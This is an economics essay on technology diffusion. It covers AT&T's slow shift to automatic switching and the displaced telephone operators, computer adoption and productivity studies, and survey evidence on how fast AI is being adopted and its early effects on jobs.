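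### Why AT&T took nearly a century

The telephone company AT&T is a better test of how much the organization of a business can slow adoption, because it could raise money easily and made its own equipment. It was also the largest American employer in the 1920s. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

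In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) give different reasons for the first 30 years of delay and the next 60. Part of the early delay was due to the equipment. AT&T found no real savings in its trials in the early 1900s, and machines could not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. But a few small independent companies were already using Strowger's switches, so the technology worked well enough for some networks.

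AT&T's particular difficulty was that operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They couldn't dial a name until AT&T printed letters next to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire or replace buildings, change its accounts and teach the public to dial, partly through announcements in cinemas.

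Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such connections can block automation. Each activity in the business, such as billing, combines a task of its own with a task that all activities share, here the switching of calls. Let *s* be the saving from automating either task, and *b* the benefit of doing both by the same method, whether by hand or by machine. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, the unit cost of an activity is

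- 1 − *b* if people do both tasks
- 1 − *s* if machines do only the switching
- 1 − 2*s* − *b* if machines do both

Automating only the switching saves money if *s* is greater than *b*. If *s* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.08, automating only the switching raises the cost from 0.92 to 0.95, while automating everything lowers it to 0.82. A firm in this position has to change all its activities together or leave them alone, and changing them all requires a much larger investment.

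Feigenbaum and Gross built the model to fit AT&T, so it shows only that their explanation is coherent. Employment records give the explanation some support. After a city switched to dial telephones, its telephone companies employed nearly 50 percent fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, as one would expect if other people had to take over the operators' remaining duties.

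By the same reasoning, the uses of AI that require the least reorganization will probably spread first. A bank can add a fraud-detection program without changing much else, whereas a hospital that lets AI make diagnoses may have to rearrange the work of many people.

Over the next 60 years, the pace of automation depended more on the size of cities. A network of *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have over a billion. Operators' work therefore became much more complicated as a city grew. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, a city with 100 times as many subscribers saves about 10,000 times as much by automating. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least partly switched, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest.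 Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it switched.

AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain the delay. Its regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. Automation also took about as long in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991.

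### The night a city switched

The change was sudden for the operators in any one city. The telephone company typically spent two or three years preparing, but engineers then took only a few minutes to cut the wires to the manual switchboards and connect the automatic equipment. Most cities with up to 100,000 people converted all their telephones at once.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these cutovers, as the telephone companies called them, to measure how automation affected workers. They found the dates in AT&T's records and in more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. Their main sample has 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare changes in employment in cities that switched with changes in cities that had not yet switched.

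The comparison would mislead if AT&T had chosen cities where jobs were already plentiful. Larger cities switched earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. They also found that employment rates in the cities they compared had followed similar trends before the switch. Some of the timing was close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

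AT&T hired mostly young white women born in the United States as telephone operators. As soon as a city changed to automatic switching, the number of operators among such women aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent, eliminating between 1.5 and 2 percent of the group's jobs. The loss affected a larger share of these women, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and others took their places. Nearly 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

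### What happened to operators and the women who came after them

Individual operators were hard to trace from one census to the next because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, which often linked a woman's census records before and after marriage. They traced about 27,000 women who had been operators in 1920 or 1930 to the next census. They compared operators whose cities adopted automatic switching between the two censuses with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and family background from the same neighbourhoods.

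Operators whose cities switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census, which reduced the number who stayed in the job by about a third. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. For women who had been over 25 at the first census, that gap was about 7 points. Those still at work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators elsewhere. (The census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so this compares the usual pay for each occupation rather than what the women earned.)

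These results describe women ten years after the census that recorded them as operators, which could be anything from a few months to ten years after the cutover. Many had not recovered by then, but one later measurement is not enough to calculate a half-life.

High turnover probably limited the harm to operators. If 40 percent of a workforce leaves each year and everyone is equally likely to go, only 36 percent of the original staff remain after two years. A company with two years' notice of a cutover could fill the vacancies with temporary staff and have far fewer permanent operators to dismiss. AT&T's companies did use temporary operators before a cutover. Turnover would not protect workers this way in an occupation where people stay for decades.

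The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 were not working. Older operators were more likely to move away after a cutover, whereas American factory workers exposed to Chinese imports became less likely to take jobs elsewhere.

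Young women who reached working age after a cutover did much better. The best estimate is that the share of women aged 16 to 25 with jobs rose by 0.03 percentage points in cities that switched, even though the lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 percent of the group. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it is possible, though unlikely, that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

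Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. On average, the women worked in occupations that paid about 1 percent less, or 2 percent less for those under 21. The losses therefore fell mainly on women who were already operators, just as losses during the China shock fell mainly on existing American factory workers.

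Feigenbaum and Gross think employers created new jobs because suitable workers had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This kind of recovery requires employers that can expand. In cities that depended heavily on manufacturing or faced weak demand during the Great Depression, the job losses appear to have outnumbered the new jobs.

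### Slow across the country, sudden in each city

Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The manual share had a half-life of about 13 years in that decade, even though the Depression slowed investment. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The 1930 count was the highest of any census in the period, although nearly a third of AT&T's telephones were already on dial service. Someone looking only at national figures for the occupation would not have seen that operators in more than a hundred cities had lost their jobs to automatic switching.

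Operators can lose their jobs suddenly even when a country adopts automatic switching slowly, because towns switch at different times. Suppose a country has 40 towns of equal size, and each year one of them switches and dismisses three-quarters of its operators overnight. Nationally, less than 2 percent of the original jobs disappear each year. But each operator works normally until their town switches, and then has a three-in-four chance of losing the job at once.

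Staggering the cutovers probably helped, because only a small number of operators were looking for work at any time and some could transfer to cities that still needed them. If every city had switched in the same year, all the operators would have had to look for other work at once, which might have caused serious crowding of the kind Levy Yeyati models. Nobody can test this with the telephone data, because no country in these studies switched all at once. The data do show that spreading adoption over decades did not protect the women whose city had just switched.

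The cutovers were staggered because each exchange needed its own equipment and small towns had little to gain from automation. By contrast, a company that automates its customer service with software can install the same program in every call centre in the same month.

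## How firms and workers adjusted to computers

The claim that a technology takes about 20 years to spread through workplaces comes from the personal computer, and Scott Alexander used it to estimate how fast AI will spread. Computers also changed office work more than electric motors or telephone switches did. Economists have tracked both the firms that bought computers and the occupations that grew as a result, and the occupations took longer to adjust.

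### How long computers took to spread

In 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking employed adults whether they used a computer at work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) puts the share who did at 25 percent that year, 37 percent in 1989 and 46 percent in 1993. By October 2003 it was 55.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

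If the share grew steadily between surveys, it passed half in about 1997. The usual figure of 20 years is about right if we count from 1977, when the first mass-market personal computers went on sale. Counting from the IBM PC of 1981 gives 16 years, and counting from the early 1950s, when businesses installed their first room-sized computers, gives more than 40.

Growth had also slowed by then, to about two percentage points between September 2001 and October 2003. Adoption may have been nearly complete or barely half done, depending on how many workers would ever use a computer. The table applies the half-life formula to both possibilities.

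| Year | Workers using a computer | Half-life since the previous row, if everyone eventually would | Half-life if only 60% ever would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 25% | | |
| 1989 | 37% | 20 years | 8 years |
| 1993 | 46% | 18 years | 6 years |
| 2003 | 55.5% | 36 years | 6 years |

If the ceiling is assumed to be 60 percent, the rate was roughly constant, as in the simplest model. A ceiling well below 100 percent was plausible in 2003, when about 80 percent of managers and professionals used a computer at work but only about 26 percent of construction and production workers did. A forecaster who misjudges how much work suits a technology can therefore misestimate its half-life by a factor of several.

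The survey also counted any computer use. Three-quarters of users went online or sent email, and two-thirds did word processing. A secretary who had swapped a typewriter for a computer counted the same as one whose employer had rebuilt the office around a database. Similarly, a motor turning an old line shaft had counted as electric power.

### Why firms gained more after several years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) looked for the missing productivity gains in individual firms, using data on 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994.

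A draft of the study, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), explains the method. They began with each firm's growth in output and subtracted the part that growth in labour and ordinary capital would explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

They then tested whether the remainder was larger at firms whose stock of computers had grown more, measuring changes first over one year and then over longer periods. Comparing 1990 with 1991 mostly captures the immediate effects of new computers, while comparing 1987 with 1994 also captures what firms later learned to do with them.

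Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. In a draft of the study, which used 600 firms, it was two to five times as large.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that firms benefit from computers only when they also reorganize work and train staff, which takes years. They cite a wholesaler that installed a computer system to manage its stock and then changed how it handled goods. Its productivity grew by more than 9 percent a quarter. It held much less stock of each product but used the savings to carry more products, so its total stock hardly fell and did not reflect the gain.

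Errors in the records could explain part of the pattern. A firm's stock of computers changes less in one year than in seven, so an error of the same size obscures more of the effect in the one-year comparison. The data also cover only eight years, so they can't show when the gains stopped growing.

National productivity growth eventually picked up, and from 1995 to 2000 it was about twice the average of the previous 25 years. Economists disagreed about the cause. Robert Gordon argued that the industries making computers accounted for much of the improvement and that there was little evidence of extra gains in the industries using them.

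### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described how investment in reorganization distorts productivity statistics. They called this the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. It buys computers, and for two years ten employees stop serving customers to write new procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year all 100 serve customers again and produce 115 units, 15 percent more than at the start.

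The fall is partly an illusion, because the ten employees were producing valuable new procedures that statisticians don't count as output. If statisticians valued the procedures at what the work cost, the firm would still have produced 100 units a year. The later rise is also partly an illusion. By the third year the firm owns procedures that cost 20 units, which statisticians don't count as capital. If interest and upkeep come to 20 percent of that cost a year, they take up 4 of the 15 extra units, and the real gain is 11.

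The firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied fit the second half of this curve better than the first. Their computers roughly paid for themselves in the one-year comparison, so on average the firms showed no visible dip. An early dip is also poor evidence that gains will follow, because an insurer whose new system never worked would have produced the same 90 units in each of the first two years.

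### Routine jobs in old and new firms

Computers could take over tasks that follow fixed rules, such as filing, bookkeeping and repetitive machine work. Esposito and Zhang report that the share of employment in clerical and administrative occupations gradually fell as computers spread. That decline could have come from layoffs or employers hiring fewer newcomers.

Esposito and Zhang measured each industry's exposure to automation by counting 1980s patents for automating the occupations it employed. They then separated firms that had existed before 1977 from firms that hired their first employees later. In industries one standard deviation more exposed, the older firms had by 1982 lost additional jobs equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment. Newer firms had offset less than one percentage point of that loss.

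By 1998 the extra loss at older firms had grown to about 9 points and the extra gain at newer firms to about 6, but both margins of error were larger than the estimates. The early losses are clear, but the evidence for a later recovery is only suggestive. Personal computers can't have caused much of a loss that was already visible in 1982, a year after the IBM PC went on sale. Older kinds of automation and that year's recession are more likely causes. When Esposito and Zhang ranked industries by the amount of routine office work instead, they found no clear pattern in either group of firms.

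The timing of new kinds of work is also uncertain. By one count of census job titles, jobs with titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of work in 1990, and jobs with titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000. This rise would fit a long delay between the arrival of computers and the arrival of the jobs they made possible. But another researcher, using different lists of titles, found that the share of new work fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

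### Younger and older men in the growing occupations

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) provides better evidence on who changed jobs. It compares the spread of computing and communications technology after 1980 with that of manufacturing innovations after 1900, such as electricity and the assembly line. For each period, it uses census records of men aged 16 to 64 to measure how much faster employment grew in the occupations most exposed to the new technology.

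An occupation counted as exposed to computing if its workers were concentrated in industries that spent heavily on it, and as exposed to the earlier innovations if they were concentrated in manufacturing. The table shows how much more employment grew in an occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher. (The article's text gives the 40-year figures for all men as 0.1 and 0.2 percent, but these are changes in logarithms, equivalent to about 10 and 21 percent.)

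| Group | Computing, after 20 years | Computing, after 40 years | Manufacturing, after 20 years | Manufacturing, after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 4%* | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 5%* | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Aged 30 to 64 | 2%* | 6%* | 13% | 18% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The manufacturing occupations had made about four-fifths of their 40-year gain by 1920, and men of all ages joined them. The computing occupations grew later in their 40-year period, with only about two-fifths of the gain made by 2000, and young men accounted for most of the growth after that.

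The measure of exposure to computing is crude. It ranks hairdressers and clergy among the ten most exposed occupations because it reflects what their industries buy rather than what the workers do. Adão and colleagues repeated the comparison using the share of each job that consisted of cognitive tasks, and found much the same difference between age groups. This suggests that, among men, the shift away from less cognitive work happened mainly because fewer young people entered it. But the study leaves out women, who held most clerical jobs, and it measures relative growth rather than layoffs, so many routine workers may still have lost their jobs.

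The 40-year comparison of age groups is also weak evidence about incumbents. A man of 64 in 2019 had been 25 in 1980, so nearly everyone in the older group had started work after computers began to spread. Adão and colleagues therefore followed men born in the same year from one census to the next. If men of all ages had moved into the exposed occupations together, a single average for each decade would describe every birth year well. Such averages explained 64 percent of the variation between birth years in the manufacturing period but only 3 percent in the computing period. Ordinary career paths could explain part of this contrast, but the contrast remained large after they allowed for a separate trend for each birth year.

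In 2003, 58 percent of American workers aged 55 to 64 used a computer at work, the same share as among those aged 25 to 34. The older workers learned to use computers in the occupations they already had, but few moved into the occupations that computers helped to expand.

### Why different skills slow a workforce down

Adão and colleagues' explanation is that the manufacturing jobs of 1900 resembled the work that other men already did, while the computing jobs of 1980 did not. They measured this by dividing each occupation into manual, routine and cognitive tasks and calculating the distance between any two occupations:

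distance = sum over tasks of (share in the first job) × ln(share in the first job ÷ share in the second job)

Suppose a farm labourer's work is 70 percent manual, 20 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, and a factory hand's is 60, 30 and 10. The distance between them is about 0.03. If a scientist's work is 10, 10 and 80, the distance from the farm labourer is about 1.29. In 1900 nearly 40 percent of employed men were farmers or farm labourers, so many of them had a short distance to go. (Nobody recorded the tasks of jobs in 1900, so Adão and colleagues had to use descriptions published in 1977.)

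Distance also mattered within the computing period. In occupations one standard deviation further from the rest of the economy, exposure to computing raised employment less than half as much as in the average occupation, but it raised wages more. This would be expected if employers wanted more workers but few people had the skills.

Their model shows how this slows the whole workforce. Each generation chooses its skills when it starts work and keeps them. The number of its members who work with the new technology, relative to the old, depends on two things:

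relative labour supply = *η* × (relative wage now) + *ψ* × (relative wages the generation expected when it started)

Here *η* measures how readily people with fixed skills switch jobs when wages change, and *ψ* measures how strongly newcomers respond to those changes when they choose their skills. If the new work requires similar skills to the old, *η* is large, so existing workers move as soon as wages rise and employment adjusts almost immediately. If the skills are very different, *η* is close to zero. Wages in the new occupations then jump and stay high, which draws in young people, and employment grows only as they replace retiring workers.

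Pay in the occupations exposed to computers rose quickly in the 1980s, but employment did not clearly respond until after 2000, by which time the pay advantage was shrinking. If firms had been slow to adopt computers, wages and employment would both have risen late. So the delay in these occupations came from the supply of workers rather than from firms' demand for them.

Adão and colleagues also considered whether young people in the early 1900s had found it easier to learn new skills. That would explain why the young entered faster, but not why older men moved too. They acknowledge they have not shown that the distance between jobs explains the whole contrast. To match the two periods, they set *η* to zero for computing and to infinity for manufacturing, but the measured distances alone don't imply such extreme values.

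With the settings for computing, the model implies that about 6.9 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, a half-life of ten years. In the model, 1 in 36 workers retires each year, so the half-life would be 25 years if every new generation chose the new occupations at the same rate. The gap closes faster because the first newcomers see the highest wages and choose those occupations in unusually large numbers.

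Adão and colleagues say that people already working in 1980 could expect to miss half of the overall adjustment. That overstates their result, because their measure is relative to the size of the innovation. Their formulas imply that these workers would miss about 29 percent of the eventual change in employment, averaged over a remaining career of 36 years. Someone ten years from retirement would leave with half of the change still to come.

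### Computers and electrification compared

The table lists these dates beside those for electric motors. The measures of adoption differ: the one for motors is a share of factory power, and the one for computers is a share of workers.

| | Electric motors | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| First use in business | About 1883 | Early 1950s |
| Start of rapid spread | About 1899, under 5% of factory power | 1977, first mass-market PCs |
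| Adoption reaches half | By 1919 | About 1997 |
| Faster national productivity growth | From 1919 | From about 1995 |
| Exposed occupations halfway through their 40-year growth | Before 1920 | After 2000 |

Both technologies took about 20 years to reach 50% adoption counting from when they began to spread quickly, and roughly 35 to 45 years counting from their first use in business. Other starting dates can change which technology appears to have spread faster. Adão and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who found that computing spread more slowly than electricity and raised productivity less, even though the prices of both fell at similar rates.

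A large company that bought computers in 1987 saw much of the benefit within seven years. The economy as a whole took far longer because other firms were still buying their first computers.

The workforce differed more between the two periods than the firms did. Occupations tied to the new manufacturing methods made most of their 40-year gain in the first 20 years. Those tied to computing took more than 20 years to make half of theirs, though employers were already paying more for these workers in the 1980s. How fast a workforce adapts to AI may therefore depend on whether the growing jobs use skills that experienced workers already have, a question Adão and colleagues leave open.

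## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

American workers are adopting AI about three times as fast as they adopted the personal computer. But AI assisted with only about 6 percent of working hours in mid-2026. About a quarter of US firms say they use it. People arguing about the pace of AI often quote one of these figures as if it stood for the others.

### People, hours and firms

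*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, reports that 40 percent of American adults surveyed in August 2024 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Among employed people, 28 percent used it at work, and 11 percent did so daily. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

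The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. The table's figures for all adults come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), and those for workers come from the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The last three rows come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey.

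| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which AI assisted | about 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | about 1.6% | 2.2% |

The current series starts higher than the figures first published for 2024, so comparing the old 40 percent with the new 62 percent would exaggerate the growth, as would comparing the old and new figures for hours.

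Most of the increase in hours came from new users. If people who used AI in the week before the survey account for all the assisted hours and work as long as everyone else, AI helped with about 15 percent of a user's working time in 2024 and 16 percent in 2026. The time each user saved stayed at a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Users estimated these savings themselves, and the survey doesn't show what they did with the time.

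Use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) used answers from nearly 14,000 workers to calculate how many people in each occupation use AI, and for what. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses it. But among the people who do a given task, the share using AI for it is above half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and below 70 percent for every task. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

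AI use by firms is harder to track because the US Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function. By that measure, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the survey.

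After an executive order renamed the technology, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share of firms answering yes barely changed, from 24.2 to 25.0 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of unsure firms rose to 13.9 percent, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

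Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Across the six surveys before the renaming, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of those with fewer than 50 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). So the share of workers whose employer uses AI is higher than the share of employers that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

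About 41 percent of workers were using AI for their jobs at the start of that winter. Even if everyone at the firms that reported using AI used it, about 9 percent of workers were using it at firms that said they didn't. The surveys don't match exactly, because the firm survey covers only the past two weeks and the worker survey includes government employees. Still, the gap suggests that many people have started using AI without their employer deciding they should, or perhaps even knowing.

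Other counts of firms give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them with the Census figure. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the American businesses that make payments through the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Census figure is the best of the three for American business as a whole.

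Adoption can also be widespread while use is light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Compared with computers and the internet

The share of workers using AI rose from 33 to 45 percent in less than two years. The same increase in the share using a computer took about five years, from 1987 to 1992. The half-life formula gives a similar ratio. If every worker eventually uses the technology, half of the remaining gap closes in about six years for AI, compared with 20 for computers in the late 1980s. If only 60 percent ever do, the half-life is about two years for AI, compared with eight for computers.

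The internet is a closer match. Esposito and Zhang report that 16 percent of employed Americans used it at work in 1997, 26 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2001. The share was still 42 percent in 2003, so a forecast that extended the growth up to 2001 would have been far too high.

Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread about as fast as the internet, but this depends on the starting date. They count from the 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model that few people outside research had a use for, which means AI took seven years to reach 45 percent of workers. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it took three and a half years. The internet took about six years to reach 42 percent after it opened to commercial use in 1995, and computers took 11 or 12 years to reach 45 percent after the release of the IBM PC.

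Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore cost and intensity of use. A personal computer was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. This difference helps explain why AI has spread so fast, though the speed is still real. It also limits what one can infer about the later stages of adoption, because a free chatbot doesn't make it cheaper to reorganize a claims department. There is no matching record of the hours people spent on computers in the 1980s, so nobody can say whether people use AI less intensively than they used computers at the same stage.

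Firms have lately been adopting AI faster. The share of firms using AI in the Census surveys, averaged over three surveys at a time to reduce noise, grew by about half a percentage point a month from November 2025 to May 2026 and by about 0.9 points a month from then to September. If every firm eventually uses AI, half of the remaining firms would adopt it in six or seven years at the average rate over the whole period.

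Firms expected this growth. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched those plans. More than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the share reached 21.7 percent in late June. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI six months later. By October, slightly more than that were using it.

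Forecasters of AI as a whole did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too slow. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

That sum suggests that people are doing more than dabbling in AI. But it comes from customers worldwide, and a company running AI agents continuously may spend more than thousands of chatbot subscribers combined. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while the typical worker's use barely changes. Revenue also reflects what buyers expect from AI, which may differ from what they get.

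### Cautious users and bold ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where decisions matter most. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models are harder to understand, and so harder to test for every situation in which they will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

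AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from the most careful institutions, while the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can simply type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

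The occupational data fit both descriptions. The St. Louis Fed found that only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of what AI can do predicted 61 percent. Workers also use it less than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules, where errors are serious or records are private. But 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share. People who can decide how to do their work often find uses that nobody foresaw.

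A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision and takes the blame if it's wrong. This kind of consultation has spread quickly, and AI Futures Project is right that the older examples don't reflect it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about handing decisions over to AI, and AI Futures Project's figures for doctors, lawyers and programmers don't show that happening.

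The group's case rests mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of what they do internally and already use their own models for research. The group also cites a survey in which 51 percent of public employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies. Both figures are evidence of strong interest, but the contracts don't show what soldiers do with the products, and some public employees may only be using AI to draft letters.

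The group also argues that AI can help install itself. They say it needs little installation because people can consult it as they would an assistant. The number of workers who use AI at firms that report not using it supports this. They also say a superintelligent AI could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this is conjecture.

Scott Alexander's shorter estimates of the diffusion gap rest on a more practical possibility between these two, that AI could do the technicians' and trainers' share of the work. No study here measures this. Adoption among firms has accelerated recently, as it would if AI were easing its own adoption, but adoption also accelerates in the early part of any S-curve. The St. Louis Fed's results suggest that the pace still depends partly on how quickly people learn. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose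 jobs suited it were also more likely to use it at home.

### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety limiting progress. Better software lets a car drive in harder conditions, which produces data for improving the software further. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in a few hours. For cars, the process took more than two decades, because mistakes could kill people and companies had to expand gradually.

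AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to how much data current AI needs to learn, and says future AI may need much less.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, was giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11 California barred them from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety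 recalls, one without a fix.

A few strange errors were enough to halt the cars' freeway service, even though their average record was far better than human drivers'. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI that needed less data to learn might have understood the closure, as most teenagers would, so AI Futures Project could be right about the cause of the errors. But the AI's developer would still have to convince the regulator.

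The boldest company did determine how fast driverless taxis spread, but only on roads where officials allowed them. Half a million rides a week is about 70,000 a day, in a country where people make hundreds of millions of car trips daily. An AI company doesn't need such permission to use an unreleased model for its own research, so Waymo's experience is a better guide to how fast hospitals and insurers will adopt AI than to how fast AI companies will, and those are the users AI Futures Project cares about most.

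### Early effects on jobs

Most employers report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, cited by Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. The answers two years earlier were nearly the same. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

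These surveys count firms, so a firm that dismisses 5,000 people counts the same as one that dismisses five. Managers may also fail to notice a reduction in hiring, since the people affected never joined the firm.

Payroll records are better suited to finding that kind of effect. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) compared young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. According to Esposito and Zhang's summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting with it. If employment of young workers in the less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent over the same period, a relative fall of 16 percent would mean an actual fall of about 8 percent.

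Revelio Labs, which tracks the workforce through professional profiles, repeated the comparison with its own data. By August 2026 it found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations were 29 percent below those in the least exposed. Revelio also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than other firms, though growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools.

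The two sources agree, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one data set, but their agreement doesn't show that AI caused the whole gap. Employment in computer systems design, the American industry most exposed to language models, peaked in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared but also when the economy was coming out of the pandemic. Employers who had hired too many programmers would have cut back on beginners even without AI.

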